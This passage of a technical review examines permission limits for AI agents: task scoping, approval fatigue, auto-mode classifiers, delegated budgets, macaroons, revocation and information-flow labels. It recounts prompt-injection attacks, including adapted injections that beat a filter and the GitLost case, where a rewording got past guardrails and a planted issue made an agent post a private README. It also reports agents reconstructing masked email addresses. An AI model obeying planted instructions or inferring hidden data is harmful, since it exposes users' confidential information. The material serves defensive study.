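The hard part is deciding which plans are good enough before running them. A model that underestimates how good the local summary would be will request access that Dana's task doesn't need. The agent may also have to look at some data before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest allowing limited exploration first and requiring a separate request for any further access.

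### Requests that leave the action open

A model can derive a tight limit only if the request contains one. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content:

| Type of request | Example | What outside content determines |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to this one | Nothing |
| Parameters open | Pay the bill in this file | The recipient and the amount |
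| Action open | Do everything on the to-do list at this address | What the agent should do |

With no defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the request left the action open, and in 63.9 and 43.3 per cent of cases for the other two types of request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 83.3, 54.6 and 36.2 per cent, in the same order. These are small, older models, so the difference between types of request is more informative than the rates themselves.

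AutoDojo also adapts its attacks by having another model rewrite each injection over six rounds, based only on which earlier versions succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions in text, stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded. The rate was 54.2 per cent for requests with an open action and 17.3 per cent for fully specified ones. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a list contains, an attacker only has to add an ordinary-looking item to the list.

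Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which all restrict the agent's actions, kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every type of request. Ma and colleagues explain that when a request doesn't specify the action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading. Part of their protection therefore comes from blocking actions the user wanted. For example, an agent that can only read a to-do list can't do the tasks on it. Progent reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points, and DRIFT reduced it by 18 to 25 points on two of the models.

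The user can often supply the missing limit in a few words, for example by adding "but only post to Slack, and only to me". Zhou and Zhang describe a similar arrangement, in which an agent may follow a manager's task list using only actions that someone approved in advance. Without such a limit, someone has to approve the actions after the agent reads the list.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of about 93 per cent. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

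In an experiment, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command disguised as a routine prompt. The website Hyrax reports that 143, or 13.6 per cent, caught it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Testers may be less careful than people protecting their own work, but the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

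A classifier, another model that judges each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic calls this arrangement auto mode and has made it the default on several Claude Code plans. It remains optional for enterprise customers and API users. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent's actions, the user eventually gets a prompt.

The classifier is useful because it doesn't get tired and rarely interrupts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's earlier measurements, in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of real traffic and let through 17 per cent of real "overeager" actions. Many users would accept those error rates to avoid answering thousands of prompts, but the risk would be too great where a single mistake could delete a production database. Anthropic warned that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review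 on high-stakes infrastructure.

The classifier can also lack information that a person has. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it knows too little about the surrounding systems. In an outside test described by Machine Heart, the classifier missed 81 per cent of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from software operations. Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier because the agent made the change by editing a file. The miss rates of 11, 17 and 81 per cent come from different kinds of cases, so none of them is the classifier's general error rate.

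An attentive person can still do better than either figure suggests, as the zero in Progent's test with human review indicates. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. That is plausible, although users may reject plans because they dislike the proposed code, without noticing anything about permissions.

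The alternatives also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured. It describes turning prompts off as unsafe in most situations. A sensible approach would use fixed rules for actions that are never acceptable and a classifier for routine actions within the grant. People would then get only a few requests for wider access, each stating the operation and any less intrusive alternative. Zhou and Zhang also suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold.

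### Who may widen a limit

An agent can use text it reads to choose among the actions it has permission to take, but the text can't expand those permissions, even if the platform restricts it to "yes" or "no". As Zhou and Zhang note, a one-word answer is enough to release a confidential file, so the answer has to come from a source with authority to approve the release.

| System | Who may widen a limit during a task | What constrains the decision |
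|---|---|---|
| Progent | A person, a rule for particular tools or an automatic setting | The solver identifies every widening, and standing prohibitions remain in force |
| ToolFence | An isolated model or the operator's software | The new permission covers exact arguments and a limited number of uses |
| MiniScope | The user | The user approves permissions that may each cover several tools |

Progent's guarantee depends heavily on its settings. If an operator automatically approves every widening of the policy, the solver still identifies those changes, but the policy can grow as far as the standing prohibitions allow. ToolFence avoids interrupting anyone, but a persuasive chain of records could mislead its reviewer. MiniScope leaves the decision to the user, who may be too tired to decide carefully.

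A person also can't approve anything beyond their own authority, so Dana may be able to let her agent edit project B but not read project D.

A code repository may be able to widen a coding agent's limits. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists decisions that the software around a model has to make, based on building one such product and examining others. A repository can contain settings that start programs or allow tools. These let a team configure everyone's agent the same way, but anyone who can change the repository can change the settings. If the platform applies them as soon as a developer opens a downloaded project, a stranger can give the agent permissions on the developer's machine without having to mislead the model.

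Joshi therefore requires that such files grant nothing until a person has decided to trust them. He also requires the platform to keep approved permissions where the model can't change them. Otherwise the agent could approve its own actions by editing a file, as the unconfined process did in Commey's tests. By Joshi's own assessment, his product meets both requirements. A third requirement, that the platform apply refusals before permissions from any source, remains unresolved in his product.

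Trusting a whole repository is still a very broad approval, because a developer who trusts it today may download new settings with tomorrow's update. A safer rule would let the repository's settings remove permissions immediately but require the developer's approval for every permission they add, including those in later updates. A comparison like Progent's could distinguish the two kinds of change if the settings are written in a language that a solver can analyse.

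## Limits across delegated agents, repeated calls and withdrawn permission

Even a limit that suits the task can fail over a whole run, because most of the checks described so far assess each call separately. OBPE's guarantee, for instance, covers only what a single call may do. Zhou and Zhang describe a run that exceeds the user's limit even though every call stays within its own. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one item. Both do, so the user ends up with two.

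No agent received more authority than the one above it, since "buy one item" was within the first agent's permission. But copying an allowance to two agents lets them spend it twice. Copying a read permission does not cause this problem, because two agents that may both read project A can still read only project A between them.

### Reserving a shared allowance

An operator could divide the allowance in advance, for example by letting only one of two purchasing agents buy the item. The agents then don't need to coordinate, but dividing the allowance can leave part of it unused. If two agents each get half of a $100 budget, neither can buy an item that costs $80.

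Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record instead. Before a purchase, the system reserves part of the allowance for that operation, and no other agent can use the reserved part. The system has to check the allowance and reserve it in one indivisible step. If it does these separately, the two agents can still both succeed:

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Items left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks: one left | | 1 |
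| 2 | | Checks: one left | 1 |
| 3 | Reserves one and buys | | 0 |
| 4 | | Reserves one and buys | −1 |

A database can combine the check and the reservation in a single update:

```sql
UPDATE allowance
SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE task = 'T17' AND remaining >= 1;
```

Whichever agent's update runs first reduces the remaining number to zero. The other update then finds no row that meets its condition and changes nothing, so the gateway refuses the second purchase. When the shop confirms the first one, the system moves the item from "reserved" to "used". At every moment it must keep:

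*used* + *reserved* ≤ *limit*

This works only if every purchase goes through the reservation. An agent with a browser signed in to the shop could buy a second item without checking or updating the record.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Delegated agents also need limits on which operations they may perform. An agent could use token exchange to get a narrower token for each agent it delegates to, but each exchange requires a request to an authorization server. With attenuation, the holder of a token can narrow it without contacting any server, and the recipient can narrow it further but can't widen it.

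*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token of this kind. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature computed with HMAC. HMAC is a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

Suppose the tracker issues a macaroon for Dana's agent. It picks a secret root key *K* and an identifier *id*, and computes the first signature:

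*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

To limit the macaroon to project A, the tracker uses that signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "project = A")

The agent receives *id*, the caveat and *s*₁, but neither *K* nor *s*₀. When it delegates a reading task to a second agent, it adds a caveat of its own:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read")

It passes on *id*, both caveats and *s*₂. The second agent can add more caveats in the same way, but it can't remove the last one. A macaroon without that caveat needs the signature *s*₁, which nobody can calculate from *s*₂. The second agent also can't change "read" to "edit", because the signature would no longer match.

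When the second agent makes a call, the tracker uses *id* to find *K*, recomputes the chain of signatures and compares the result with *s*₂. It must also check every caveat against the request. In Birgisson and colleagues' procedure, the target collects the conditions that hold for the request and rejects the macaroon if any caveat is not among them. The tracker therefore refuses the call if it doesn't understand a caveat. This makes a caveat much safer than a token field that a target can ignore, such as the name of the acting agent in an exchanged token.

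*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons and studies several constructions. According to Birgisson and colleagues, it gives complete security proofs for three of them. The proofs concern the signatures, so they do not protect against a target that checks the signature but does not check a caveat.

The HMAC design also limits verification to the service that issued the macaroon. Verification requires the root key, and anyone with that key could forge a macaroon with no caveats. A gateway run by another company can add a restriction but can't confirm that the macaroon it received is genuine. Versions based on public keys avoid this problem but require much more computation.

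Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use them. A third-party caveat can reduce that risk by requiring fresh proof from another service, for example that Dana is still logged in. That service checks the condition and issues a second, short-lived macaroon as proof. The client ties this proof to the first macaroon before sending both, so a dishonest recipient can't reuse the proof elsewhere.

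If an agent adds the caveat "one item" to a macaroon and gives copies to two purchasing agents, both copies are valid, and the shop will accept both unless it keeps a count. A third-party caveat could require each agent to get proof from the service that holds the shared allowance, which would issue it only after reserving part of that allowance. The proof would have to name a specific purchase, or an agent could reuse it until it expired.

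Old macaroons can also gain new powers if the target changes. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Macaroons issued earlier may have no caveat about operations, because there was nothing to exclude, so the service should refuse deletion under them and permit it only under new ones.

### InterSAGE's narrowing chain

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, apply attenuation from the time a developer builds an agent. Their proposed protocol has four stages:

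1. The developer declares a set of capabilities, *S*<sub>declared</sub>.
2. The operator who deploys the agent chooses a subset of it, *S*<sub>max</sub>.
3. A registry checks that *S*<sub>max</sub> is within *S*<sub>declared</sub> and signs it into the agent's identity card.
4. When agents A and B work together, their session gets at most the capabilities on both cards, *S*<sub>max</sub><sup>A</sup> ∩ *S*<sub>max</sub><sup>B</sup>. The policy of the agent that receives the request can reduce this further.

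A parent agent can give a child agent only a subset of its own capabilities. The child's card expires no later than the parent's, and the operator can limit the number of delegation levels.

Suppose the developer of a reporting agent declares that it may read projects and send mail, and the operator selects only reading. The registry then signs a card without mail access, so a later mistake in the runtime policy can't grant it. Zou and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured policy can never grant unauthorized capabilities, but this holds only for policies applied after the registry signs the card. If the operator selects mail access by mistake, the registry will sign a card that includes it, because the developer declared it.

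The intersection in the fourth stage prevents an agent from using a more powerful one as a confused deputy. It also prevents an agent from delegating a task because it lacks the capability itself, which is a common reason to delegate. The reporting agent can't have a specialist mail agent send its report, even if Dana wants it sent, because the reporting agent has no mail capability. The operator would have to add that capability to the reporting agent's card, making the card broader than the agent's own work requires.

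*InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves formal verification, performance measurements and attack tests to later work. The design also depends heavily on the registry, and the authors say a compromise of it would be catastrophic. Restricting each child agent to a subset of its parent's permissions does not limit the children's combined use of them. Two child agents whose cards permit a purchase can each make one unless something else tracks the total.

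### Session history and budgets in Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway that keeps a record of the whole session and consults it before each call. An agent's scope has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, action types *A* and data classifications *D*, and the forbidden combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

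(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The first three parts can only shrink, while the list of forbidden combinations can only grow.

A session also has a budget that limits, for example, the number of irreversible actions, the depth of delegation and a score for potential damage. A child's limits can't be higher than its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts toward them. Muruaga proves that the resources a child can reach within the damage budget are a subset of those its parent can reach.

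The proof follows a single chain from parent to child. In the two-purchase example, each purchasing agent can be within its parent's budget, and the theorem holds whether they buy one item or two. The system can stop the second purchase only if both branches share a running total, which the proof doesn't require. In one of Muruaga's tests, the gateway refused a third transfer under a limit of two, so the budget works when all the actions count towards one total.

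The session history deals with combinations. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and permission to send outside mail, yet the operator may not want it to do both in one session. The gateway records the types of action that the session has used and refuses a call that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga's composition result is that no sequence of permitted calls can produce a prohibited outcome, on these assumptions:

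- Every prohibited outcome requires some pair of action types, and *X* contains at least one such pair for each outcome.
- The gateway decides calls one at a time. Otherwise one agent could read a file while another sent a message, and each check would find the other action missing from the history. This is the same race as in the two purchases.
- The list of forbidden pairs stays fixed during the session.

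The proof is by contradiction. If a prohibited outcome occurred, the session must have included both actions of some forbidden pair. But when the second action arrived, the gateway would have found the first in the history and refused the second.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. With its full list of pairs, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected tool calls. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 per cent of them succeeded. Someone also has to assign each tool to the right action type. In another benchmark, a classification based on the type of attack labelled two data-export tools as "write", and attacks that used them got through.

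An agent can avoid every forbidden pair of actions by reading a secret, writing it into another document and sending that document internally. Muruaga blocks this with rules on ordered sequences of three or more actions. An attacker can still read a secret in one session and send it in another, because each session starts with an empty history. The user's declared task can also lift the ban on a pair before the session starts. If Dana asks an agent to read confidential issues and mail a summary to a client, the rule against reading and then mailing is lifted, so it cannot stop a message to an attacker.

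Muruaga compared this system with Progent, which enforces a policy on individual tool calls, using AgentDojo, the same model for both and hand-written policies. Neither system let an attack succeed. The agents completed similar shares of their ordinary tasks while under attack:

| Tasks | Progent | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Workspace | 88.5% | 86.7% |

The weighted average difference was 1.6 percentage points in Progent's favour, within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set for treating the systems as equivalent. The comparison used a version of Progent from before the one with a solver for policy updates, and Muruaga's public repository doesn't include the Progent run files. More importantly, two results of zero can't show whether the session history stops attacks that rules on individual calls would miss. AgentDojo's tasks also use a single agent,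 so the comparison doesn't test delegation.

The evidence on delegation comes from 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote, with chains of two to eight steps. All 99 had the expected outcome. They are useful tests of the software but provide little evidence of what an outside attacker would find.

A separate test inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the model could not refuse it. The success rate of attempts to send data out of the system fell from 75 to 100 per cent to zero, and that of attempts to manipulate records fell from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, so a history of action types can't distinguish them from legitimate calls.

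### Retries after a timeout

A single agent can also exceed a limit by repeating a call. Suppose the gateway reserves the one permitted item and sends the order, but receives no reply before the deadline. The order may have failed, or the shop may have completed it and the confirmation was lost. If the agent orders again, the user may get two items.

The usual remedy is an identifier that stays the same across attempts. A shop that supports duplicate detection recognizes the identifier and doesn't execute the order twice. Ordinary software retries by resending the same request, which makes the identifier easy to preserve. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan. It might change the arguments, split the order or switch to another shop's tool, and the second attempt would no longer look like a repeat of the first.

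A gateway can prevent many such repeat orders by attaching the identifier to the reservation instead of the wording of the request. The first order still reserves the whole allowance, so none is left for an order at another shop. The agent can then retry only at the original shop, under the original identifier.

Someone still has to settle what happened to the first order. If the system releases the reservation too early, the agent may buy a second item, but if it never releases it, an order that failed will block the task forever. What the system can do depends on the service:

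| If the service can | The system can |
|---|---|
| Recognize a repeated identifier | Retry safely, though it may not learn whether the first attempt worked |
| Report an order's status | Mark the reservation as used, or release it |
| Cancel an order | Try to stop it before it takes effect |

If the service can do none of these, the cautious choice is to treat the item as bought until a person checks whether it was. A refund may repair a duplicate purchase, but not a duplicate message that disclosed something to the wrong person.

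### Approvals that outlive their conditions

An approval can also go out of date. Muruaga's gateway requires a token from an approval service for actions with a high enough impact score. The token contains a hash of the action, its target and its parameters. It can be used only once, within one session, and before it expires. In Muruaga's tests, the gateway rejected tokens that were expired, already used or attached to different parameters.

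These checks establish that the request is the one somebody approved, but not that the reasons for approving it still hold. Suppose Dana approves a message to Alice, the contact at a partner company, and the platform queues it for the evening. That afternoon the partner replaces Alice. The message and the address haven't changed, so the hash still matches.

The gateway therefore has to check the conditions again just before it sends the message. It can do this only if the approval service recorded them in a form that software can test, such as "Alice is the partner's current contact". An expiry time is a cruder safeguard because it only limits how old an approval can be, and an approval can become wrong before it expires.

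Single-use approvals also complicate retries. If the gateway marks the token as used when it sends an order, and the order times out, a retry needs a new approval. The gateway could instead treat a retry with the same identifier as the same use, but one approval could then lead to two purchases unless the service detects duplicates.

### Records in each system

No single component has all the information that these decisions require:

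| System | What it has to record |
|---|---|
| Platform | The current version of each grant, the agents that received part of it, and how much of any shared allowance is used or reserved |
| Gateway | Each request's identifier, the grant version behind it, the session's earlier actions, and the outcome, including "unknown" |
| Approval service | The exact request, who approved it, the conditions, the expiry time, and whether an agent has used the approval |
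| Target system | Which tokens are no longer valid, which request identifiers it has processed, and the results |

The gateway should record each request in its evidence log before sending it. If it waited for the reply, a crash in between could leave a completed purchase with no record. Muruaga's gateway refuses an action if it can't reach the store that holds its evidence log. The first entry can't show whether the action succeeded, so the gateway needs to add a second once it has the outcome.

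### Withdrawing permission

How much an operator can prevent by withdrawing permission depends on how far the work has gone. Before sending a request, the gateway can check the grant version recorded with it against the current version. If Dana has withdrawn the grant, the gateway drops the request and releases its reservation.

This works for agents whose calls pass through that gateway, but agents elsewhere may hold tokens that the target still accepts. With macaroons, a target that keeps its root keys in a database can delete a key, and every macaroon derived from it stops working. If the target instead encrypts the root key inside the macaroon's identifier, it needs another way to revoke access, such as a list of revoked macaroons, a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service, or a very short lifetime. Short lifetimes are practical partly because HMAC signatures are quick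 to compute. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a conventional RSA signature took 458.

In *InterSAGE*, revoking a parent agent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants, which is a sensible default for a compromised agent. Zou and colleagues suggest caching cards to reduce calls to the registry and notifying the caches of revocations, but a verifier that misses a notice could go on accepting a revoked agent. Revoking a whole branch can also be too broad if two teams share an agent and only one withdraws its permission. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

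Revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the gateway has already sent. The shop has the order, and only the shop can stop it. Withdrawing the grant blocks a retry, but a first attempt that timed out may still have gone through. The platform therefore has to keep a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the old grant version, even though the grant no longer permits anything new.

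Revocation is least effective after an agent has read or disclosed data. If Dana's agent loses access to project A, the tracker will refuse its next read, but the issues the agent read earlier may remain in the model's context, a cached summary or another agent's notes. The platform needs separate controls on those copies. If the agent has already emailed the summary to Alice, Dana can't remove it from Alice's inbox by withdrawing permissions.

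## What permission checks do not control after data is read

The tracker's check on reading an issue ends once it returns the issue. If the agent then posts a comment, the next check covers who is posting and where, but not where the text came from. As Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. Two calls can therefore pass every check and still result in a disclosure that nobody permitted.

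### A private file in a public comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma demonstrated this on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature in which an agent carries out a written task when something happens in a code repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes Noma's test workflow. It ran whenever GitHub's automation assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in response. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The data took this route:

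public issue → agent → README file in a private repository → agent → public comment

The issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive and contained instructions to fetch the files. The agent read one README from a private repository and one from a public one, then posted both publicly. An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue.

The workflow was allowed to read the private repository and to comment on the public one, so both permissions worked as configured. The model's guardrails blocked the planted instruction when it came alone, but Noma got past them by rewording it. Noma used its own repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), so the demonstration shows that data can leak this way, but not how many organizations are exposed. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains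 that a workflow can't read other repositories by default, so someone has to add a token that covers them.

In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned of this kind of leak, in which an agent under an attacker's influence could put secrets into public issues, pull requests and comments. Its first mitigation was to isolate the agent in a container with a firewall and a trusted gateway for MCP calls. A firewall can stop the agent from sending a file to an attacker's server, but it doesn't stop the agent from putting the file's contents in a comment, because the workflow is supposed to write to GitHub.

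The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation. It also reports Noma's view that the flaw can't be fixed in code. Noma may be right about the model, but ordinary code can stop data from a private repository from reaching a public comment.

By 12 July, the specification for GitHub's gateway included default limits on such flows. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged that day, lets a workflow turn the limits off entirely or exempt particular tool servers from the check on how visible a destination is. The product's strict mode rejects the first option but accepts the second, so data can still leave through an exempted server. It is unclear whether the demonstration had anything to do with these changes.

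### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send data out. He was describing a 2025 attack in which an issue in a public repository led an agent to reveal private information about its user. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, applies the term to the 2026 case, in which the agent could read private repositories, took in text from strangers and could send data out by posting a comment.

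A theft by prompt injection needs all three, so removing any one of them blocks it:

| What the operator removes | How to do it in a GitHub workflow | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Use a token that covers only the public repository | An attacker can still get the agent to post misleading comments |
| Untrusted content | Show the agent only text from people the maintainers trust | The agent can still post a secret by mistake |
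| Outside communication | Let the agent write only where the private repository's readers can see it | An attacker can still get the agent to damage private data |

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's recommendations, which cover all three. For a workflow that sorts public issues, removing access to private data is probably the least disruptive, because the job rarely requires private code. The repository filter may not do this, because GitHub sets it to "all" by default. The token may then be what limits which repositories the agent can see.

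Removing untrusted content is harder when the agent's job is to read what strangers write. GitHub's filter gives each item a trust level based on its author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it. For agents that sort issues, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends a fairly low minimum level, which still admits issues from first-time contributors. Maintainers can set the filter to raise an item's trust level when it gets a label or a thumbs-up, but a malicious issue that looks like a sensible request might well get that endorsement too.

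Cutting off outside communication requires finding every channel an agent could use, including web requests and even the name lookups that `ping` makes. Zhou and Zhang point out that sending a record to a hosted service for processing also discloses it to that service, although the user may think of this as part of the work.

The second row of the table also shows that a leak can happen without an attacker. Millstone and colleagues note that an agent doing what the user asked can read a secret with one tool and then use another tool to send it in an ordinary message.

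### Hidden values that agents worked out

OBPE, the gateway that removes private fields from replies, greatly reduced leaks in its trial, but agents still worked out some of the hidden values.

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered its context. The agent put each address together from a person's visible name and the organization's usual format, sometimes while explaining why it wouldn't disclose the address. Anyone who knows that Ana Ruiz works for a company that uses `first.last` addresses could do the same.

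In a separate trial, an agent searched on an email field that the gateway masked in replies, and reported how many records matched. Two addresses contained `@partner`, one contained `yara` and one contained `singh`. The agent received no address, but the counts revealed parts of the field's contents. The trial's automatic measure recorded no failure because no exact value had appeared. Of the two models used to grade the answers, one classified this answer as disclosing a protected fact, and the other classified it as revealing only the existence or category of the data.

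Each count reveals a little information, but a few answers combined can reveal much more. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one value among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Removing a field therefore shows only that the value was absent from one reply. A stronger property, called noninterference, requires that the hidden value have no effect on anything the agent can observe. Let *d* and *d′* be two versions of the tracker's data that differ only in the hidden value, and let *R* be everything the agent receives, including counts, errors and the order of results. Then noninterference requires:

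*R*(*d*) = *R*(*d′*)

The row counts break this rule, because the agent would have received a zero if no hidden address had contained `singh`. Millstone and colleagues use the four reconstructed addresses to illustrate the same gap, but those don't necessarily break the rule. An agent that works only from a name and a naming convention will make the same guess whatever the hidden field contains, even if the guess is right, as it was here. Noninterference alone wouldn't prevent such guesses. The operator would also have to hide the name or the convention, or accept that the address is not much of a secret.

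The row counts are easier to address, though each fix has a drawback. A gateway could forbid all searches on hidden fields, but its own rules sometimes need those fields to decide which records the agent may see, so it would have to distinguish its own search conditions from the agent's. It could also refuse to report small counts, but the agent could still work them out from larger ones. If the minimum is five, the agent could learn that partners filed 20 issues and that 19 of those came from people other than Singh. Both counts are permitted, and the difference shows that Singh filed one. To prevent this, the gateway must consider earlier queries. Millstone and colleagues suggested limits of this kind but did not test any.

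### Labels that travel with the data

A rule that forbids sending mail after reading confidential files, like the one in Muruaga's gateway, blocks the mail even if it contains nothing from the files. Information-flow control aims to be more exact by labeling data, carrying the labels along as software copies and combines the data, and checking them before the data goes anywhere.

GitHub's design uses two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records where data came from, and the integrity label records how far to trust it. Let *S*ₐ and *I*ₐ be the agent's secrecy and integrity labels, and *S*ᵣ and *I*ᵣ those of the resource it wants to use. GitHub Next gives these rules:

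- The agent may read if *S*ᵣ ⊆ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊇ *I*ₐ.
- The agent may write if *S*ᵣ ⊇ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊆ *I*ₐ.

An agent that is allowed to read the private repository has the secrecy label {private}. The repository has the same label, so the read satisfies the secrecy rule. A public issue has an empty secrecy label, which doesn't include {private}, so the agent can't write there. The rule compares the source of the data with its destination, which ordinary permissions don't do.

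When GitHub Next published this account, the product enforced only the integrity half of the design. It tracked data from private repositories but did not stop it from leaking. A working secrecy rule with correct labels would have blocked the comment in Noma's demonstration.

The rule is also so strict that an agent with permission to read a single private repository couldn't post "Thanks, we're looking into it" on a public issue. A more flexible system could start the agent with an empty secrecy label and add a tag whenever the agent reads something private. The agent could then comment freely until its first private read. The system would have to treat everything the model wrote after that as private, because any text in the model's context may have influenced its output.

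### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 deal with this by keeping data out of the context of the model that plans the work. The first, CaMeL, has one model write a plan from the user's request before anything untrusted arrives. Suppose Dana asks an agent to send project C's status note to the client contact named on the project's page. The plan might be:

```python
note = read_note("C")
page = read_page("C")
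contact = extract_contact(page)
send_mail(to=contact, body=note)
```

A second model, which has no tools, finds the contact in the page. Ordinary code runs the plan and records where each value came from. Before sending the mail, it checks whether this contact is allowed to receive a note from project C. Text planted in the page can change the value of `contact`, but it can't add a step to the plan, and an attacker's address should fail the check. If the attacker substitutes the address of someone who is allowed to read the note, the check passes and the mail goes to the wrong person.

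The second design, FIDES, lets the agent choose its next step as it works. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that FIDES carries confidentiality and integrity labels through messages, tool arguments and results, and hides sensitive results behind variables. It checks the labels before each tool call. If the agent only has to move a confidential report to another folder, it can pass the variable to the tool without the text entering its context, and its later messages don't become confidential. If it has to read the report to choose the folder, the text enters its context and its later messages do become confidential.

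Both designs work best when the request determines what the agent should do. If Dana asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, CaMeL's planner can't write the steps without seeing the list. FIDES can let the agent read the list, but any action the agent then chooses carries the list's low-integrity label. The system has to refuse such actions or make an exception.

### The cost of keeping labels

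Comparing labels is fast. Shah and Kathrotia of Google built software that records each movement of data between an agent's context, memory and outside systems. In tests on 240 runs with deliberately inserted faults, the checks that didn't need a model took microseconds. Checks that do need a model are slower, and an attacker can try to mislead that model because it also reads untrusted text.

Shah and Kathrotia also describe RTBAS, which has a model judge which earlier data a call depends on, so that it doesn't have to treat every later message as private. RTBAS prevented all targeted attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with a small loss of useful work. However, a wrong judgement can remove a restriction that should have stayed, and a fixed benchmark can't measure how often an attacker could cause such an error.

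Producing the labels is probably the larger burden. The system needs to track who wrote each item in a reply, who may read it, and who can read each destination. This is fairly easy on GitHub, because a repository's visibility is a simple setting and GitHub records each author's relationship to the project. Even so, release notes from March 2026 show that GitHub had to correct its gateway's secrecy labels for workflow data and job logs, which used a wrong default. The same release closed five gaps in how the gateway classified operations and labelled replies. If private data gets a public label, the flow rules will let it through.

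A tracker that restricts access to individual issues would have to return those restrictions with each issue. The Confluence case described earlier suggests that some services don't provide this information. Destinations are also difficult, because people join channels and mailing lists after a message is sent.

### Where labels disappear

Copying text can separate it from its label. GitHub's filter treats everything in a private repository as approved, so if a colleague pastes a stranger's bug report into a private issue, the filter treats the report as approved even though its author never was. An agent can also copy a confidential paragraph into a service that doesn't store labels, and the next agent to read it may have no record of where it came from.

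Labels can also disappear inside the platform. When a conversation gets too long, the platform may replace older parts with a summary. If the summary has no label, later checks have nothing to compare. If it takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one comment from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders. They cite a test in which summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the user's constraints. The test measured instructions rather than labels, but its result supports storing labels outside the text that the model rewrites.

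Long-term memory has a similar problem. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging notes kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study of a shared memory for data analysis, in which the system had to record 75 to 90 per cent of the data's history to block the measured leaks. Labelling only the most obvious sources may therefore give much less protection than an operator expects.

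The platform also has to create the labels itself. In one test, one planted line with a false claim about its origin made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to the call that produced it fixed this.

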